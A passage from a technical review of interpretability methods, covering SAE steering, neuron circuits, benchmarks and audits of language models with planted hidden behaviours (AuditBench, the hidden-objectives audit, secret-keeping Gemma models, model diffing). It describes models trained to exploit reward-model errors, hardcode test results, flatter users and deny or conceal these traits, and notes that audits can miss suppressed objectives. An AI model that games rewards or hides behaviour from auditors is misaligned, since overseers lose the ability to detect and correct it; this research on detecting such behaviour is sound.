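Filtering also seems to change which concepts count towards the average. A concept whose feature fails the filter drops out, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts. The result is useful to someone who can choose among many features, but not to someone who needs to steer with a concept that has only an input feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched each tag to features that fire often in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere, and kept the 50 best pairs. On several of the 11 forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

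Some of this gain comes from easier concepts, since a tag like "baseball" is simpler than many Neuronpedia labels, and prompting also scored higher with the tags. The LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, so it isn't directly comparable. However, on the rating for the concept alone, the features came close to prompting, which they hadn't with Neuronpedia's labels. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which suggests that accurate labels matter more here than a separate test for output features.

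Picking the highest-scoring features may still not be best. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tend to steer about equally well, and suggests adding such neighbours to the selection. This makes sense if the dictionary has split one concept into several features.

These replies show that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but they don't give much reason to use SAEs for steering in practice. Prompting is still better, and anyone with enough labelled data to choose a good feature could use that data to train LoRA or ReFT-r1. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and think its value lies in research, where it can confirm what a feature does.

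### Circuits made of plain neurons

Marks and colleagues needed far fewer nodes for their circuits when they used SAE features than when they used neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that comparisons like this use the wrong neurons. Earlier work treated the entries of each MLP's output vector as neurons, but the MLP's second matrix has already mixed the neurons together there, so single entries have no special meaning. Single entries are meaningful in the longer vector inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

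Arora and colleagues, all of them at the research organisation Transluce, tested both kinds on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the nodes by their estimated effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the top $k$, and held everything else at its average value. If $m$ is the difference between the two verbs' logits, the share of the model's preference that the circuit preserves is

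$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every node is at its average. For example, if $m$ is 4.0 for the whole model, 0 for nothing and 3.6 for the circuit, the share is 0.9. The paper calls this faithfulness, but it is nearer to what this report calls coverage. The researchers also removed the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

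Circuits made of the inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries, and only somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by estimating effects with RelP instead of integrated gradients. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the neurons also came close to the Gemma Scope SAEs, and a wider SAE made little difference.

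RelP freezes attention patterns and normalisation, much like a local replacement model, but it also freezes the nonlinear part of each neuron. In newer models, a neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose they are 2 and 3, so the neuron's value is 6. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, which is twice the neuron's value. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication so that the parts add up to 6. It needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needed ten in this study.

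Neurons also have no reconstruction error, whereas the SAE circuits could include error terms as nodes. Because neurons are part of the model, this method could work on recent models that have no transcoders yet, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, found 257 neurons with a large enough effect, and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. The other 234 are presumably harder to interpret. The 23 neurons formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that match the supernodes from studies with cross-layer transcoders. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". But even among these 23, one neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly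 to Houston.

This study did not compare neurons with transcoders on the same prompts by the same measure. The agreement with the transcoder studies comes from a few case studies in which the researchers already knew which groups to look for. One result does go beyond the original example, since changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions about state capitals.

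To make such circuits easier to read, the same team built ADAG (*Automatically describing attribution graphs*), an automated pipeline for circuit tracing. Arora and colleagues say that it largely solves two problems with their method, the lack of a principled way to group neurons and poor descriptions. If ADAG's descriptions turn out to be as good as those for transcoder features, there will be little reason to train transcoders just to get smaller circuits.

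### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods for finding the part of an activation vector that carries a particular variable, such as the country a city is in. The test replaces the part each method finds with its value from another prompt. If the method found the right part, the model's answer should change accordingly.

The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses examples of the intended change to train a set of directions. SAE features were no better than single entries of the activation vector, a weak baseline because these entries are "neurons" only in the loose sense that Arora and colleagues object to. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which one team improved on the earlier results with low-dimensional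 and nonlinear projections of the activations.

DAS learns from examples of the variable that the test measures, whereas the SAE was trained without a target variable. This difference can explain why the SAE did worse than DAS, but not why it did no better than the raw entries.

The benchmark also tests methods for finding circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs. On Llama 3.1 8B, RelP and a simpler gradient method both found circuits with an average distance of 0.08 from the model's behaviour, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. RelP's advantage therefore seems to be greatest for single neurons.

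### Looking for unknown concepts

*Position* (2025) argues that most of these negative results are irrelevant because, in probing and steering, the researcher supplies the concept. SAEs may be weak at such tasks and still be good at finding unknown concepts, for example when an auditor wants to know what biases a classifier but has no list of possible causes.

Marks and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in their paper on sparse feature circuits. They trained a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier relied heavily on gender. Using a method called SHIFT, they inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and ablated those that seemed to be about gender rather than profession. This removed most of the bias without requiring any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

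SHIFT is impressive because a linear probe would have needed those missing examples to separate the two concepts. But the researchers had introduced the bias themselves, so they knew what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this and the few other successes each cover a single case, and that the baselines vary in rigour. The SCR test in SAEBench automates the same idea. Chanin found its scores unreliable, but a person reading the features might still do better.

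Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to a real search. They wanted a detector of machine-written text that could give reasons, for example to a student accused of cheating. They ran texts through Gemma 2 2B, recorded each SAE feature's highest activation, discarded every feature whose automatic label didn't predict its activations well, and trained a logistic regression on the rest. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

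| Detector | Text like the training data | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Grammar and punctuation counts | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Published Gemma Scope SAEs | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| The same SAEs, trained further on this kind of text | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| SAEs trained further on the fine-tuned detector | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

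The SAEs on the ordinary model did worse than the fine-tuned detector on familiar text but better on unfamiliar text, especially after further training. This appears to contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that SAE probes perform poorly on unfamiliar data. However, the table doesn't include an ordinary linear probe on the unmodified Gemma 2 2B. Dugan and colleagues suspect that machine-written text is already linearly separable in the base model. If so, a linear probe might do just as well. Fine-tuning the whole model may simply have caused overfitting.

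The more relevant result is that the features revealed several suspicious cues in a dataset of academic peer reviews. Every trained detector was nearly perfect on this dataset, even the one that counts grammar and punctuation, which made Dugan and colleagues suspect a flaw in the data. One feature, for double colons after bold section headings, was active in 54,293 machine-written reviews and only 11 human ones. Another, for opening square brackets, was active in 22,541 machine-written reviews and 7 human ones. Probably no one would have thought to build a probe for either. On more varied text, the published SAEs relied partly on web-page code and software licences, which indicate where a text came from more than who wrote it.

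To check the labels, Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite texts to remove one feature at a time. The rank correlation between a feature's importance and the effect of removing it was 0.69 to 0.81 for the peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for the more varied text. The researchers then tried to disguise machine-written texts as human. A general request to make the text sound more human changed at most 8.7% of the detectors' decisions, while three rounds of rewriting with a list of the active features changed 60% to 100%. Some of that difference arose because the list was updated after each round and the general request got no feedback. In an informal check, about half of the labels matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad, covering cases in which the feature doesn't fire.

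Simpler methods can also find such cues. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature for punctuation that separated human from machine-written text with an AUC of 0.82, because the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop. When they ran an ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, an SAE feature led them to many wrong labels, but logistic regression also flagged the mislabelled sentences.

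In both cases, though, the SAE came first, and confirming a cue with a baseline is easier than discovering it with one. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear probe mixes all the cues into a single direction, while an SAE lists them separately. For the peer reviews, an SAE could therefore point to double colons where a probe would show only that formatting matters.

There is some evidence that SAEs are better suited to discovery, but much of it consists of examples without a strong competing method for comparison. The negative results on known concepts don't support the claim either, and they give some reason to doubt it. A feature that misses French living rooms will also miss things in a search, and a dictionary trained from another seed might contain different cues.

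The case for SAEs would be weaker if a capable language model could find the same cues by reading a few hundred texts from each class, if people could find as many using labelled neurons, or if most of the cues suggested by SAEs failed to predict anything on new data. To test this fairly, researchers could hide several cues in a dataset, give SAEs to one group of people and the simpler methods to another, and compare how many real cues and false alarms each group reports in the same time. Audits of models with planted behaviours are the closest existing tests.

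## Using these tools to audit a model

An audit is a search for a behaviour, aim or piece of knowledge that neither the model's developer nor its answers disclose. Researchers can score an audit only if they know what there is to find, so they usually plant it. They train a model to behave in some odd way and to deny this when asked, then give it to auditors who don't know the secret.

Suppose that a company has fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to give financial advice, and a customer suspects that it favours one bank. An auditor who has the weights of both the fine-tuned and the original model could work in this order:

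1. Ask many ordinary questions about savings and loans. Keep the answers that favour the bank, along with answers to similar questions that don't.
2. Run an SAE on both groups and look for features that are more active in the first.
3. Run the original model on the same text with the same SAE. A feature that is equally active in both models probably responds to the words in the text and not to anything the company added.
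4. Find the token where the answer turns, such as the bank's name, and trace a graph for the difference between its logit and a rival bank's.
5. Write down what the resulting hypothesis predicts for new customers, and test it on both models.

The first four steps only produce a hypothesis. If the fine-tuned model doesn't favour the bank on new questions, the hypothesis fails, however interesting the feature or graph. The studies below mostly test one or two of these steps at a time.

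### The hidden-objectives audit

The best-known audit of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

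The auditors used behavioural tests, analysis of the training data, and SAEs. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the audit as a success for interpretability, because the teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed a team that had no access to the data. But a team that can search the training data may find the objective there without using any SAE features. The comparison therefore shows that broad access helps, but not how much the SAEs contributed.

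Two techniques from this audit need no access to the model's internals, and later studies compare SAEs against them. In user sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, the auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. In both cases, auditors hope the model learned to keep its secret only when it answers as the assistant.

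A human team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, so four teams produce only four results. Comparing tools requires many more results, so researchers have begun using AI agents as auditors.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts. One model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, another gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and a third hardcodes the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible.

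The team planted each behaviour in two ways and hid it in two ways, which gave 56 models in total. To plant it, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that display the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To hide it, they trained the model on replies that don't reveal the behaviour, either by imitation or with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions and made the models confess less.

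The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was auditing in every condition, and in most it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 per model.

The SAE tool used a Goodfire dictionary for layer 50 of the original Llama model. It ran the audited model on 50 general questions and took the 50 most active features at each token. It then removed features about syntax, along with tokens where the features had no common theme, and gave the agent the rest. The three best tools instead had a second language model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and showed the agent all the audited model's responses together. Sheshadri and colleagues call this scaffolding.

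| Tool given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the model's reply), scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

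SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Interpretability tools as a group helped on one type, the models trained on documents and trained by imitation to hide their behavior, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO to hide their behavior, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and used KTO for hiding, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

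The strongest example in favour of SAEs is a model that opposes AI regulation when someone asks about specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. On a single model, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, but the researchers had 56 models to pick an example from. They had also used this model when tuning the SAE tool's filter. The agent did better with scaffolded prefilling and with scaffolded text completion, finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with each.

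Despite these results, SAEs might do better when used in the working order above. The agent couldn't choose which text to run through the SAE, so it never saw the features active on a suspicious answer. It also couldn't see the original model's features for comparison, and it couldn't ablate or steer a feature. A more capable agent, or a person, might also have learned more from the same evidence.

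### Evidence that doesn't help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether a tool's output contained good evidence about the planted behaviour, and found that good evidence often failed to improve the agent's results. On the model that hardcodes test results, the SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This feature is very close to the planted behaviour, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. Evidence is much easier to recognise for someone who already knows the answer, so judging a tool by whether the right feature appears somewhere on a list will overstate its usefulness.

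The agent never used unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and it missed behaviours that it would normally have found.

In an SAE audit, the quality of the feature list matters more than its length. Even a short prompt activates many features, most of which concern the text's topic, language and grammar. An auditor who reads all of them will find something suspicious in almost any model.

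### Secret-keeping Gemma models

The AuditBench results come from a 70-billion-parameter model. For smaller models, the main evidence comes from two studies based largely on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. In the first, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models to play a guessing game. Each model has a secret word, such as "smile", and gives hints without saying the word or confirming a correct guess. The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

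They used a Gemma Scope SAE with 16k features at layer 32 and took the features with the highest average activation over the model's response. They also tried the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which words it would predict there. Every method had ten attempts per model:

| Method | Words per attempt | Secret found at least once | Attempts that succeeded |
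|---|---|---|---|
| Another model guesses from the hints | 1 | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75% | 35.0% |
| Prefilling after three rounds of the game | 1 | 70% | 57.5% |
| SAE | 5 | 55% | 35.0% |
| Logit lens | 1 | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE | 1 | 35% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 1 | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Asking directly | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The SAE clearly does better than asking the model, so the secret is present in the activations and the dictionary has features for it. But the SAE's 55% score allows up to 50 candidate words per model, whereas Gemma 3 12B scored 95% using only the hints and one guess per attempt. The researchers note that guessing from hints wouldn't work on a model that hides an objective, and that the logit lens suits secrets of exactly one token. Both points are fair, but neither shows that SAEs would do well where the other methods fail.

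The second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two kinds of secret. Some Gemma 2 9B models answer as if the user were a woman and others as if the user were a man, but all deny knowing the user's gender. A Llama 3.3 70B model follows encoded instructions but never reveals them. This time the auditor was a small language model, which had to guess the secret from the audited model's response and a tool's output.

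To choose features, they multiplied each one's average activation by a factor that favours rare features. If $\bar{a}_f$ is the average activation on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is the share of all tokens on which the feature fires, then

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \, \ln\frac{1}{d_f}$$

In an invented example, a feature with an average activation of 12 that fires on 40% of all tokens scores 12 × 0.92 ≈ 11. A feature with an average of 4 that fires on 0.1% of tokens scores 4 × 6.9 ≈ 28 and ranks first. This scoring removes much of the grammar-related clutter from the ranking with almost no extra work, and anyone with a Gemma Scope SAE can use it.

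On ordinary prompts, the SAE and the logit lens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information taken from the original model generally didn't help, so the useful information came from the fine-tuning. The exception was the encoded instructions, which the original Llama can partly decode. When the auditors demanded the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instructions. The interpretability methods did worse, and nearly every method failed on the guessing game.

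Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without computing anything about its secret, so there is nothing in its activations to find. But it has to represent the secret to use it, for example when writing a hint. An auditor should therefore run the SAE on text where the suspected behaviour occurs, not on the model's denials.

According to a footnote in the second study, the researchers trained the guessing-game and gender models in an earlier draft without any unrelated chat. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the interpretability methods look unrealistically effective on the guessing game. In the final version, unrelated examples outnumber relevant ones ten to one. The 20 models in the first study seem to have learned only from game conversations, so the 55% is probably too high as well.

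### When the dictionary has no feature for the behaviour

All of these audits used an existing SAE, trained before the model was given its secret. An SAE trained on a base model often works reasonably well on the chat version, but a good average fit is weak evidence that it captures one added behaviour.

As an invented example, suppose that fine-tuning adds a new direction $\mathbf{u}$ to the residual stream, and that the closest feature in the old dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it and a JumpReLU threshold of 2. If the model writes $\mathbf{u}$ with a strength of 4, the feature's pre-activation is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is below the threshold, so no feature fires and the whole change ends up in the reconstruction error. If the strength is 10, the pre-activation is 3 and the feature fires, but it reconstructs only 9% of the squared length of the change. The auditor sees a feature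 whose label describes something else, and the other 91% is still in the error.

Old dictionaries were still useful, probably because most planted behaviours combine familiar concepts in a new way. A dictionary trained on ordinary text has features for "smile", AI regulation and programming contests, but it is much less likely to have one for "oppose regulation when the user mentions a specific bill". An old dictionary can therefore show an auditor the topic of a hidden behaviour, but the auditor needs other evidence to learn what the model does with that topic. With the hardcoding model, for example, the SAE pointed to programming problems, but the agent never worked out what the model did with them.

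An auditor can compare the SAE's reconstruction error on the same text in the original and fine-tuned models, which takes little compute. A large increase on particular tokens shows where the SAE no longer fits, but not why. To learn more, the auditor can train the SAE further on the fine-tuned model's activations, as McDougall and colleagues did for the Gemma 3 chat models, or use a method that directly identifies what fine-tuning changed.

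### Reading the difference between two models

The simplest such method needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same $N$ = 10,000 pieces of web text and average the difference between their residual streams, halfway through the model, at each of the first five token positions $j$:

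$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}_j^{\text{tuned}}(i) - \mathbf{h}_j^{\text{original}}(i)\right)$$

The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning. Differences that depend on a particular text mostly average out, leaving a vector of what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text. The researchers turn this vector into words with the logit lens and a related technique, and add it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model then writes. One test model, based on Qwen2.5 7B, had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Decoding its difference vector produced the words "cat" and "kitty", and steering with the vector put cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

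The test used 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with GPT-5 as the auditor. A second language model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant GPT-5 had identified the general subject or aim of the training.

| Auditor's information | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
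| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is the clearest success for an interpretability method in any of these audits, and much of the evidence comes from small models. The method needs only some web text and two versions of the model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. But it identifies the subject of the fine-tuning far more often than the details, and an outside auditor can't use it unless the developer has released the earlier version.

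Minder and colleagues think the signal is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking weakly on every input. Removing the difference direction made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones weakened the signal, and with equal amounts of both, no auditor reached an average grade above 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or nothing to detect.

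AuditBench fits this pattern. Half of its sample conversations were ordinary chat, and interpretability tools helped mainly on the models trained on invented documents. The method should therefore work best on a small model that someone has carelessly fine-tuned on one subject. It will find much less if the developer mixed in enough other data, whether to hide something or to keep the model useful.

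### Transcoder adapters

An activation difference shows that something changed, but not which computation produced the change. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, train a transcoder on the change itself. At each layer they keep the original model's MLP and add a transcoder $T$ beside it, so that

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{original}}(\mathbf{x}) + T(\mathbf{x}) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(\mathbf{x})$$

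The original MLP handles everything that stayed the same, so all of the adapter's features describe changes made by fine-tuning. This directly addresses the missing-feature problem and makes the dictionary much sparser, with an L0 of 0.1 to 10 per layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries that have to reconstruct everything.

Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it that writes out long chains of reasoning. The most likely next token differs between the two models 39.2% of the time. Using the reasoning model's attention layers and embeddings in the original model reduces this to 28.5%, and adding the adapters reduces it to between 9.2% and 13.6%. The adapters also recover 50% to 90% of the reasoning model's gain in accuracy on most reasoning tests.

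Because the training objective includes matching the final output, one layer's transcoder can learn to compensate for another's errors. To prevent this, the researchers also trained the adapters to match the internal activations, and to work when some layers come from one model and the rest from the other. When they mixed layers this way, the predictions were always closer to the target model's than with adapters in every layer. This is good evidence against compensation, although it doesn't test each feature.

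About 8% of the features seemed to concern reasoning. Many more responded to mathematics, science and code, or to ordinary language. Hu and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace the model's tendency to write "wait" to about 5,600 features, 2.4% of the total. Removing these from the adapters shortened responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four tests. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened responses but slightly reduced accuracy.

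Researchers already knew that reasoning models write "wait", so this wasn't an audit. Adapters could be used in one, but they cover only changes to the MLPs, so they would miss a behaviour that fine-tuning had put into attention. They also have to be trained on text in which the behaviour occurs. Hu and colleagues used about 380 million tokens of reasoning transcripts, and an auditor who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is can't collect equivalent text.

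### Reference feature atlases

Another approach, useful when there is no original model to compare with, is to compare the audited model with several unrelated ones. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train one dictionary of 65,536 features on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at once. To audit a fifth model, they keep the features fixed and train only a new decoder to reconstruct the fifth model's activations from the features active in the other four. They then train a second SAE on the reconstruction error, so its features describe things in the audited model that the shared features failed to capture.

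Wu and Che planted three odd enthusiasms in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B: a fictional dessert brand, the ancient theory of planetary epicycles, and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The leftover SAE ranked a feature for the planted objective first in all six runs, three on each model. Intervening on the leftover part stopped the behaviour completely in every case and didn't affect matched control prompts. On Mistral, they also trained an ordinary SAE on the audited model and a crosscoder on a pair of models, and neither ranked the planted objective first. Training a new SAE on a suspect model may therefore not reveal what is wrong with it.

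These are impressive results on very conspicuous behaviours. In a subtler case, the leftovers would be harder to interpret because there are so many of them. The shared features leave 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained, and 73% in Qwen's, compared with 31% to 53% for the four models they were trained on. Most of this must be harmless. When Wu and Che looked for something they hadn't planted, they found a group of leftover features in Qwen about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Steering with these features changed how the model framed political questions. Wu and Che caution that this describes Qwen relative to the other four models, on the prompts they used. It isn't evidence that anyone trained the model to have a political aim.

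### Have any audits used attribution graphs?

None of the planted behaviours in AuditBench or the secret-keeping models was found using an attribution graph. AuditBench's tools include SAEs, steering and the logit lens, but none that traces a computation. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues wrote that there had been no systematic circuit study of safety-related behaviour. Later work has filled a little of this gap. Wagle and colleagues used graphs to study jailbreaks, with mostly negative results, and Hu and colleagues explained one known habit of a reasoning model. Anthropic researchers have also used graphs to confirm a suspicion that came from another tool. This is the closest that graphs have come to a role in a real audit.

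The main obstacle is that the auditor has to know which token to trace. Picking the token is easy when a model recommends a particular bank, but hard when it flatters people over several paragraphs.

Graphs can also be missing features. If an auditor traces a fine-tuned model with transcoders made for the original, whatever fine-tuning added to the MLPs can end up in the error nodes, and the graph won't explain changes to attention either. Pruning could then remove the error node that contains the planted step, leaving a clean-looking graph of ordinary features. Tracing the same prompt in both models should help, since a much lower replacement score for the fine-tuned model would suggest that the added computation lies outside the dictionary.

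Researchers can already test graphs properly. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of their planted behaviours in Qwen3 14B, and public transcoders exist for that model. Researchers could give one group of auditors graphs for tokens of their choice, give another group scaffolded text completion, and compare the two groups' success.

### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in English instead of using a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a few short phrases. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from those phrases alone. The two train together, and the verbaliser's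 reward depends on how close the rebuilt vector is to the real one.

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in a few phrases, which an auditor can read more easily than a thousand feature activations. A behaviour can also appear in the description even if no SAE has a feature for it. The autoencoders for three Claude models explain about 60% to 80% of the variance in those models' activations, although each covers only one layer. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers them for two open models, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so they aren't yet a replacement for SAEs on the smallest models.

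They have also helped find a problem that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated English-speaking users as if they were Russian. The descriptions pointed to this, and the researchers traced it to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another case, a model ignored a tool's output and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions suggested that it was relying on that answer, and attribution graphs confirmed this.

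Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, criticise how this method's descriptions are evaluated, arguing that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. If nearly all the test-like prompts in the training data were multiple-choice questions, "the model believes this is a test" and "this is a multiple-choice question" would pick out the same activations. The reconstructor could then do equally well with either description, although an auditor would draw very different conclusions from them.

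Experiments can narrow the possible interpretations without settling which is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt a vector from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The model switched to "mouse" about half of the time, which shows that the vector affects the rhyme. But Šekrst and Geld point out that, for descriptions of beliefs, a belief, a representation of the instructions, and a simple tendency towards some output would all respond to steering in the same way.

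Papers also disagree about whether training improves the descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that they become more informative as reconstruction improves. In an independent test, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), training raised the share of plausible descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7% when the verbaliser started out writing implausible ones, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% when the verbaliser started out writing more plausible ones. The paper uses the word "plausible" instead of "true" because nobody can rule out that an odd description is correct. Anthropic's version starts from summaries written by Claude and penalises the verbaliser for departing from their style, so its readable English may come more from this starting point than from the reward for reconstruction. It isn't clear whether the negative result would hold for larger models.

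SAE labels can be wrong for the same reason, since a label may describe something that only tends to occur with what the feature represents. But a feature has a fixed direction, so an auditor can test its label on thousands of new texts. Natural language autoencoders describe a single activation, which can't be tested this way, so they are better for suggesting hypotheses than for supporting them. AuditBench gives some indication of how useful such suggestions are. It tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and they beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They did better than SAEs but worse overall than the scaffolded tools.

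### What an auditor can say afterwards

An auditor who finds an SAE feature labelled "deception" active on a model's answers can report that activation, but needs more evidence to say that the model deceives people. The behaviour has to appear on new prompts that the auditor chose in advance, and it should be rarer or absent in the original model. If ablating the feature then reduces the behaviour, and ablating comparable features doesn't, the auditor can also say that the feature contributes to it. These results still don't show that the model has an aim. For example, a model that favours one bank may have learned to do so from unbalanced training data, without anyone intending it.

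Published success rates are a poor guide to how often such a finding is right. An AuditBench run succeeds if any of the agent's ten guesses is correct, but someone auditing a real model wouldn't know which guess, if any, was correct. All 56 models also had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none.

A negative finding is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Seth and Sankarapu explain that behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden objective, because a model that suppresses the objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. They recommend adding evidence from inside the model, such as linear probes and comparisons from before and after training, but accept that interpretability isn't mature enough to close this gap. An SAE search can also miss something, because the dictionary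 may lack the feature or the model may not have used its secret on the test prompts.

The AuditBench detection rates suggest that a failed search is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such behaviours 58% of the time, as the best tool does, a negative result lowers the chance to 0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 10%. If it finds them 22% of the time, the average across tools on the hardest models, the chance falls only to 16%.

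The auditor of the financial adviser could therefore report finding no sign of favouritism with a stated set of questions and a named SAE, and finding a planted preference in, say, 12 of 20 test versions of the model with the same procedure. Without such test versions, the auditor can report only what the search covered and that it found nothing.
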